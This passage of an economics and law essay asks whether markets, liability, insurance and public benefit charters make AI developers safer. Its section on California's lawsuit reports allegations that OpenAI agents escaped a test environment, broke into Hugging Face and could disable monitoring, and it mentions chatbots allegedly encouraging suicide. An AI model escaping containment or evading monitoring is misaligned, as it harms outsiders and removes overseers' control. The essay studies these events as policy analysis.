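The formula also shows when this would fail. Tomei and colleagues point out that λ is low during hype. If λ fell to 0.1, the bank would pay only $400,000 for the same evidence. *E* also covers only the buyer's own returns, unless someone deliberately includes the harm to other people. Tomei and colleagues don't think markets alone can protect society.

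Business buyers show some signs of caring about risk. According to Tomei and colleagues, uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to companies adopting AI, and some AI providers have kept up their sales by offering unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses). An indemnity gives the provider a reason to prevent those losses, but it can also reassure a buyer without making the model any safer.

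Neither fact shows how much more a business would pay for the safer of two equally capable models. To find out, a researcher would have to compare sales of models that differ in safety and little else.

### How share prices respond to AI failures

Economists usually measure investors' reactions with event studies. They estimate how much a company's share price would have moved with the rest of the market, and subtract that from the actual change to get the abnormal return. If a share falls by 3% on a day when the market's movement explains a fall of 1%, the abnormal return is −2%.

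Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, used this method on 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reported a far larger effect, an average abnormal return of −21% after AI incidents at American financial companies. But it covered only five companies, so one very bad case could account for much of the average. Companies with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than those without, so some may already have been in trouble.

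*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* examined share prices around cyber incidents from 2012 to 2022. Shares become more volatile around such incidents, and different companies' shares tend to move together, so chance movements can look like real effects. After adjusting for both, the study found no statistically significant effect across the market, contrary to earlier research. A study of AI failures that skipped these adjustments could report a share-price penalty that doesn't exist.

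Investors also respond to news about what AI can do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared companies whose shares tend to move with AI stocks to companies whose shares don't, from five days before to ten days after major model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The first group already earned higher returns, and the difference was larger around the releases. A developer that worries about its share price may therefore see as much reason to release a new model as to delay it.

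None of this measures how investors treat frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in 2024, when the two studies of AI failures came out. Google and Meta did, but they earn so much from advertising that a problem with one AI model may barely affect their share prices. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies public responses to AI incidents using 9,705 database entries, and adds financial and market measures to an existing list of responses. It shows that such responses happen, but not that they make companies more careful.

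A share price also has no reason to fall when a failure hurts only outsiders who can't sue.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The market argument assumes that customers want safer AI. In 2026 one of the world's largest customers, the US Department of War (the Pentagon), demanded fewer limits on how it could use AI and punished a developer that refused.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic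 gave up most of them but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Tomei and colleagues recommend that large buyers use procurement to set standard terms for an industry. Hegseth's order did this, but the clause removed limits instead of adding them.

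Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He called its concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

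Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

The damage spread beyond the military, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

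### How the courts and the public responded

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In March, the California court suspended the government's measures. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation challenged there, leaving contractors free to use Claude except in Pentagon work, MeriTalk reported.

People and organizations that rarely agree supported Anthropic. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs on its side from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Technology trade associations and a group of socially minded investors also filed. Many of them may have cared more about free speech or government power than about AI safety, and these briefs don't show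 what anyone will buy.

The final rulings split. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The judge noted that the Pentagon had not called Anthropic a risk until their disagreement became public, and that officials kept negotiating with the company after the designation. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

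On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably, because a model with too many constraints might shut down mid-operation. It also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to prevent it from performing some military tasks, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Similar concerns had not persuaded the California judge. In her case, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, or that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it.

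Anthropic lost its military business but kept the right to sell to other agencies, and to contractors for non-military work. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to reconsider. The case was still open in November.

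An ordinary customer can't do most of what the government did. If the Pentagon had only stopped buying, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years. The threat to billions of dollars came from the government's orders to other agencies and contractors. The dispute is better evidence of how a state can punish a company than of how markets normally work. The commercial part is still discouraging, because a customer that disliked one developer's limits found another supplier almost immediately.

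Anthropic survived and kept its two restrictions, and the share sale that Landymore reported still went ahead in November. Strong demand for its product probably helped. In April, while the government was defending its ban in court, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. A developer with a weaker product might have had to give up its restrictions.

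### Staff and recruits

A reputation for safety could also help a developer hire. Few people can do frontier AI research, and if some of them would accept lower pay to work somewhere more careful, the savings would offset some of the cost of caution. Existing staff can also put pressure on a developer. OpenAI's staff did so in 2023 when they helped to bring Altman back, although they were not pushing for more caution.

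The Pentagon dispute hints at what researchers at other companies think. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a direct competitor. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the dangers of the technology.

But signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs. The job offers that researchers accept and turn down would be better evidence, after allowing for differences in pay, computing power and the quality of colleagues. Anthropic's recruits may come for its safety work, for the chance to build the most capable models or for the shares, and a count of new employees can't separate these motives. Selective hiring could even weaken the pressure for safety at less careful companies, if their most cautious researchers leave.

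### Harms that buyers notice and harms they do not bear

The travel agency notices when its chatbot gives bad advice and pays for the mistake, so markets have a good chance of reducing failures like that. Buyers may miss other failures that also cost them money, such as a flaw that slowly leaks their data. The disclosures that Tomei and colleagues propose could help a lot with these.

Better information does much less to make customers reward safety when the harm falls on somebody else. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protected Americans who were not parties to the contract. The Pentagon, the customer, knew exactly what Anthropic's restrictions were and saw the ban as a defect in the product. Similarly, a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers will prefer the model that refuses least.

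Even a well-meaning buyer who fears a catastrophe has little to gain by paying to prevent it. Suppose a million businesses could each spend an extra $1,000 a year on a safer model, and that together this would prevent an average of $5 billion a year in harm spread across the world's population. Each business that switched would prevent $5,000 of harm a year, but its own share of that benefit would be a tiny fraction of a cent. A business that considered only its own interests would therefore buy the cheaper model. Publishing the test results would not change that calculation, but making the developer pay for the harm would.

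## Liability and insurance

Tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone injures them, even if they had no contract with that person. It can therefore make companies pay for harm to outsiders. The developer in the earlier example would lose $200 million by testing for three more months, but the testing would prevent $1.05 billion of harm, $1 billion of it to outsiders. If courts made the developer pay for all of that harm, it would keep testing.

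Damages let the developer choose its precautions, and it usually knows its models better than a legislator does. They also apply to careless rivals within reach of the courts, so taking precautions doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. But this works only if victims sue and win. If outsiders recovered only a tenth of their losses, the developer would expect to pay $150 million and would release the model today.

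### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the accident times the loss. A $1 million safeguard that would remove a 2% chance of a $100 million accident saves $2 million on average, so a company that leaves it out is negligent.

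Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to some defective products and to a few activities, such as blasting, that stay dangerous even when done carefully.

In theory, strict liability and negligence lead companies to adopt the same safeguards. A strictly liable company buys the $1 million safeguard to avoid $2 million in expected damages, and a company under a negligence rule buys it to avoid being at fault. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the rules differ in how much of a dangerous activity they allow. Suppose an experiment is worth $1 million to a developer and, with every reasonable safeguard in place, still causes $3 million of harm on average. The developer would run the experiment under negligence, because it would owe nothing, but would cancel it under strict liability, because it would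 owe damages for the harm. This matters for AI because a court is much more likely to criticize how a company monitored a model than to decide that the company should never have trained it.

Negligence is also hard to prove when an industry has few settled standards and the evidence is inside the company. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but victims still have to prove cause. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system launches other agents, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say it supplied a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts use the system's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence about the people behind it, so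 weak safeguards would count against whoever designed them.

### When a company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay in full for the harm it might cause. Shavell analysed this problem in 1986. If a strictly liable company spends *x* on care, the probability of harm is *p*(*x*), the harm is *h* and the company's assets are *w*, then the company minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*h*, *w*).

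Society would want the company to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*, where *x* is its spending on safety, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, and *h* is the harm an accident would cause. Minimizing the company's own expected costs has the same result as long as it can pay for the harm. Once *h* is larger than the company's assets, *w*, the company ignores the harm it couldn't pay for.

Suppose a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would save society $5 billion on average. But a company with $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save the company only $1 billion in expected damages, and the company wouldn't buy it.

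A company worth $1 trillion on the stock market would probably pay much less than that. Most of its value is expected future profits, which the disaster might wipe out. If victims could collect only $100 billion, the precaution would save the company just $100 million. Shareholders don't make up the rest, because they can lose no more than they invested.

Shavell found that negligence can work better than strict liability here, because a company that takes reasonable care escapes liability altogether. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. The $1 trillion company then faces these expected costs:

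| Rule | With the precaution | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | $2 billion + $2 billion in damages | $3 billion in damages |
| Negligence | $2 billion | $3 billion in damages |
| Negligence, with damages only for disasters the precaution would have prevented | $2 billion | $1 billion in damages |

The company buys the precaution only in the second row. The third row is closer to what courts are supposed to do, since a victim normally has to show that the company's carelessness caused the harm. Applying that requirement strictly therefore removes most of the advantage of negligence.

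### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat the training and use of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, subject to strict liability. When an AI system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim's loss. The company would then pay for the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe could leave it without the money or the courts unable to function.

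In the $2 billion example, suppose the precaution would remove both a 0.1% chance of the $5 trillion disaster and a 10% chance of a $10 million accident with the same cause. The disaster would leave $4 trillion of harm unpaid, which at a 0.1% chance is an expected $4 billion. To make up for that through an accident with a 10% chance, a court would have to add $40 billion in punitive damages to the accident. Without the precaution, the company would then expect to pay about $5 billion, the full expected cost to society, so it would buy the precaution.

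That award would be 4,000 times the harm. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. American courts also usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil wants to drop for this purpose.

The award depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. The right amount would be $4 billion if the court put the chance of disaster at 0.01%, and $400 billion if it put the chance at 1%. Regulators have to make similar guesses when they decide how strict a rule should be, but unlike a jury, they can revise their estimates as evidence comes in.

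A court would also have to decide which accidents count. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is little evidence of whether the same model could help somebody build a weapon. Weil would make the award depend on how much the precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. This is sensible, but it adds another question for the two sides' experts to dispute.

Finally, the proposal only works if small accidents come first. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give courts no earlier accidents to punish. And if a disaster killed everyone or brought down the government, no court would be left to award damages for it, so the threat of those damages would be empty. The law has to act before that kind of harm occurs, through court orders or safety statutes.

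### How insurers can act as regulators

Insurers lose money when their customers cause harm, so they have reason to find out which customers are careless. If a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million claim, an insurer must charge at least $10 million a year to cover it. If better isolation of the developer's test systems halves that risk, the insurer can charge $5 million a year less, and the developer gains if the isolation costs less than that.

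Insurers can also inspect a company before they cover it, require particular safeguards, and exclude practices they consider too dangerous. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. More recently, according to Tomei and colleagues, commercial building owners responded to higher premiums by installing new roofs, and cyber insurers have charged more to companies with weak security or refused to cover them.

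An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the limit of its policy. If it has promised to pay at most $500 million, a $5 trillion disaster costs it no more than a $500 million one. The developer has little reason to buy more cover, because most of the extra payout would go to victims it could not have paid itself. A government can make insurance compulsory, as Weil suggests. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did this for nuclear power, but it also capped liability, now at roughly $16 billion per accident, so the price of insurance does not reflect harm above that amount.

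Insurers also need past claims to set a price, and AI has produced few. A harder problem is that many AI claims may arrive together. A car insurer can predict its yearly costs because crashes are mostly independent of each other. But thousands of businesses use the same few AI models, so a single flaw could hit them all at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest spreading such losses through catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if the disaster happens. That money would help pay victims, but the bonds would make the developer more careful only if their cost depended on its conduct.

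### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary business insurance policies covered losses from AI for years because they didn't mention it, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". Insurers then began to exclude these losses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI.

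In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons explains that one of them removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code. A shop whose policy has this exclusion would have to pay its own legal costs if its chatbot falsely accused a customer of theft. Lyons expects years of disputes over how broadly the wording applies.

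The change is still uneven. In September, most insurers' policies did not address AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies (Lucas (2026), *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

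An exclusion could make businesses more careful, because they would bear their own losses. But it applies equally to careful and careless users of AI, so the insurer does not act as a private regulator. A victim may also have nobody to collect from if the business that caused the harm is small.

Other insurers have chosen to cover AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, started selling policies through the Lloyd's of London market that pay out when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup launched the same year, wrote a safety standard for AI agents and combined it with audits and insurance. This combination is much closer to private regulation, although it mostly concerns businesses that sell or use AI agents and the everyday failures they can already see.

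Frontier developers have far less insurance than they might need. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source told the paper the figure was much lower. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic could afford the rest, as the settlement was less than 2% of what it raised from investors a year later. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

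*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for the American government to help build an AI insurance market, so that businesses have the confidence to adopt AI faster. Such a market could still make AI safer, but only if insurers charged careless companies more.

### Suits over harm to users

Tort law works better when the victim is identifiable and the developer can afford to pay. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Other families have filed similar suits. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in another wrongful-death case, against the chatbot company Character Technologies. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design.

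States have followed with their own suits. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally under negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and consumer protection law, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November at least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

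These suits give developers a reason to fix products that hurt their users. They are a weaker guide to how courts would handle a danger from a model no customer has used.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over that kind of danger. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no other effect on what its customers use.

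The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

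A defendant could argue that such an attack was the unforeseeable act of a "rogue" machine. The complaint calls it "entirely foreseeable" and focuses on human decisions about what to test, where and with how much monitoring. The chain of responsibility is also simpler than in Mukherjee and Chang's example, because OpenAI built the models and ran the tests itself, with no customer in between.

California relies on two general laws, neither written for AI. Its Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements. Its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and lets the state ask a court to stop it. The state argues that anybody with a computer connected to the internet is exposed to OpenAI's experiments and shouldn't have to pay for protection against them.

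OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and developed a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. Other developers' trouble with their agents could make a court reluctant to define reasonable care, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

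The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of money obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would pay up to $400,000 in total penalties, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The claim about misleading the public could be far more expensive. In a 1973 case over deceptive encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted violations of a related law by the number of people misled. On that basis, misleading a million customers could bring penalties of up to $2.5 billion per defendant.

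This could give companies a reason to be honest about safety, but it also makes disclosing problems risky. The complaint uses OpenAI's own statements against it, including, Boone reports, its admission that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A developer that expects lawsuits may investigate less or write less down. The state tries to counter this by also suing over failure to disclose.

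The most important request is probably for a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it works. Such an order doesn't depend on whether OpenAI could pay for a catastrophe, and it can take effect before one happens, so it avoids the judgment-proof problem. But a judge would have to decide which safeguards are enough, and then check that a fast-changing company keeps using them.

Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, are asking a court for a much broader order, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that none of the five has a realistic plan to keep its systems under control. An order against all five would come closer to the common rule in Gan's model than an order against OpenAI alone.

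California's case against OpenAI had just begun in early December, and no court had yet ruled on its claims. Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in his 22 November newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

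## What a public benefit charter binds a company to do

California wants a court to force safeguards on OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accepted a legal duty to consider outsiders by becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. How strongly that duty binds them depends on who can enforce it and how easily a company can drop it.

### Three interests to balance

Founders create a PBC by naming at least one specific public benefit in the certificate of incorporation. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a good effect, or a reduction in bad effects, on people, communities or interests other than the company's shareholders. Its examples range from art to medicine, so making AI safer easily qualifies.

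Directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The statute doesn't set weights for these interests. For example, a developer might have to decide whether to test a model for three more months, which would cost it profit but spare outsiders much greater harm. A board that waits has met its duty, but a board that reads the safety team's warnings and decides to release the model today has very probably met it too. Delaware law accepts a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

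Directors who get the balance wrong also face little risk of personal liability. Delaware lets a company's certificate excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the PBC law, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance is not disloyal or acting in bad faith for that reason, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict.

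Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the same three interests whether a nonprofit or investors elected them: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, made this point in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. If the nonprofit fired directors for putting profit first, their replacements would owe the same duty and might make the same choice. The group proposed writing into OpenAI's certificate that the mission comes before profit, which Delaware law allows.

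### What a PBC's directors may do that others may not

An ordinary board can also delay a release, since a judge will seldom question its explanation that a disaster would hurt future sales. A public benefit charter makes a difference when the board admits that shareholders will never get their money back. *Why Public Benefit Corporations?* (2016) describes Delaware law as letting ordinary directors help workers, customers or the environment only if they mainly aim to improve shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales think ordinary directors have more freedom than this. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified advertising site, because the directors had adopted it to protect the site's community-minded culture rather than the value of the shares.

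The directors of a public benefit corporation could wait three months for testing for the sake of outsiders, even after writing in their minutes that the wait will leave shareholders $150 million worse off. They could also sell the company to a careful buyer for less than a careless one had offered. Directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control for cash must normally seek the best price, under the rule in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986).

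A public benefit charter makes it much harder for shareholders to sue over profit lost to caution, which helps a board that already wants to be careful. The law usually also allows a board to hurry if it prefers to.

### Who can take the board to court

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them. At a company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion. But if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Anthropic's listing in November therefore made it possible for investors who could never have reached 2% to sue, and a listing would do the same at OpenAI.

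Such investors would still find it hard to win, because they would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision, or that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest. If they sued on the company's behalf, as shareholders usually do in such cases, they would also need to have owned shares when the board made the decision.

People outside the company can't sue to enforce the board's duty to balance interests. The hospital whose records a customer stole with the help of a developer's model is one of the parties whose interests a PBC's board must balance. But under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because the company's conduct affects them. The hospital can sue for negligence, as it could sue any other company, but not for a failure to balance. Without this limit, a competitor or campaigner could challenge almost any business decision,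 and investors might avoid the form altogether. According to Not For Private Gain, state attorneys general also have no direct authority over a PBC board that puts profit ahead of purpose, unless the board commits a crime.

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts relevant to those standards, and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it to.

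### How benefit corporations have behaved

Delaware adapted its public benefit corporation from an older form, the benefit corporation. The nonprofit B Lab developed that form, as *A Tall Order* (2026) recounts, and most American states now offer it. Most of those states ask for more disclosure than Delaware does, including a public report that measures the company against an outside standard.

Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefits Reports*, collected early benefit corporations' reports by hand and found that fewer than 10% of the companies had met the reporting requirement. The legal form was only a few years old, so some owners may not have known about the requirement. But shareholders and the public can't learn much from it when so few companies comply.

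As of May 2025, Not For Private Gain knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced the mission of a Delaware public benefit corporation, more than a decade after Delaware passed its law on such companies. Boards may have kept their promises. It may also be that investors with enough shares to sue did not want to give up profit, and that those who cared about the mission owned too few shares.

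The evidence on fundraising is better. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, studied every Delaware PBC and found that they raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations. This seems to be partly because some investors want a social mission. Venture firms put more into PBCs after raising funds with a social aim, and less after states restricted investing on environmental and social grounds. But founders who choose to run a PBC may differ in other ways that attract money, so the comparison doesn't show that an ordinary startup would double its chances by changing its legal form. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2019), in *The Future or Fancy?*, suggested earlier that the PBC label might be only a secondary factor in venture investors' decisions.

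Dorff and colleagues expected investment in public benefit corporations (PBCs) to stay concentrated in small, new companies for some years. OpenAI and Anthropic are now very large exceptions. Altman said in 2025 that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a fully normal company (Fortune, 2025), but PBC status has not kept either developer from raising enormous sums.

Benefit corporations have not changed American business as much as their supporters hoped. The Conference Board's *Organizational Characteristics of US Benefit Corporations* (2020) concluded from a national count that the form served a subset of companies without displacing the usual focus on shareholders. New legislation has slowed over the past five years, and NYU Law's *2025-2026 Grunin Tepper Report* (2026) leaves open whether this is because the market is saturated or because interest has faded.

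These studies measure reports, investment and the number of companies. None compares the harm that PBCs cause with the harm that similar ordinary companies cause, so none tests the PBC form's value for AI safety.

### How xAI left

A PBC can become an ordinary corporation by amending its certificate. Delaware used to require approval from two-thirds of the shares, a rule that still appears in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017). The legislature removed that rule in July 2020, in an act that Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite as House Bill 341. Now, as with other amendments, the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. Companies become PBCs the same way, so the repeal made that easier too. But a person who controls both the board and most of the votes can now end the status alone, unless the certificate sets a higher voting threshold.

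xAI shows how little attention an exit can attract. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. The evidence is in state records that MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* described the following year. In May 2025, a full year after the change, Fortune still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form.

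Nevada has its own statute, so xAI's exit did not test Delaware's rules. It does show that a founder can adopt a public mission when starting a company and drop it about a year later without having to persuade the public. SpaceX later bought xAI at a valuation of about $250 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, according to its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026). Keeping the benefit status might not have mattered much after the sale, because SpaceX would have been xAI's only shareholder, and under rules like Delaware's nobody else could have enforced the duty.

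### How a company can drift against its shareholders' wishes

xAI's founder could change its status himself. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, explain how amoral drift can happen even when most shareholders want the company to keep its social commitments.

In their example, scaled up here to millions, a company can operate cleanly and make $100 million, or it can make $150 million and do $60 million of damage to other people. Society is $10 million better off if the company stays clean, but its shareholders are $50 million poorer.

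Each shareholder gives some weight, λ, to damage they feel responsible for. A λ of 0 means they don't care about it, and a λ of 1 means they count it as fully as their own money. They feel responsible for a part of the damage that matches their part of the shares. People who vote on the question assume that their vote might decide it, so they choose clean if

100 > 150 − (λ × 60),

which is true when λ is above 5/6.

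Suppose a shareholder with a λ of 0.9 owns 0.01% of the company. Clean operation is worth $10,000 to them. Dirty operation would bring them $15,000, but they subtract $5,400 for the damage (0.9 × $6,000). That leaves $9,600, so they vote for clean operation.

Now a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy all the shares for $120 million and run the company dirty. The bidder will buy whatever shares people sell, even if the bid fails to win a majority. If it succeeds, the bidder will force out everyone who refused, at a price of $110 million for the whole company. The same shareholder reasons as follows:

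- If the bid is going to fail, selling brings $12,000, and they can buy the same shares back for $10,000.
- If the bid is going to succeed, selling brings $12,000 and refusing brings only $11,000.
- The damage weighs on them only as far as their own choice decides the outcome. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, the $5,400 shrinks to $5.40.

Each shareholder therefore sells, because refusing would make sense only with roughly a one-in-five chance of deciding the outcome. Other shareholders reason the same way, so the bid succeeds and the bidder makes $30 million. Shareholders who would have voted to keep the company clean have together sold it to a bidder who won't keep it clean. A board that expects this may go dirty first to avoid the takeover.

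Nobody profits by doing the reverse. A buyer with a conscience would have to pay $150 million for the dirty company and make only $100 million after cleaning it up. Hart and Zingales assume that people get no lasting satisfaction from the damage they prevent, so nothing makes up for the $50 million loss.

### How well the theory fits AI companies

The result depends on how shareholders think about responsibility. Some might ask what would happen if everyone acted as they did. They would then compare the $2,000 gain over the clean value of their shares with the full $5,400, and refuse to sell. Hart and Zingales accept that this reasoning would undo their result, but point out that it would also undo most of economics, since people who thought this way would never shirk at work or overcharge for a used car.

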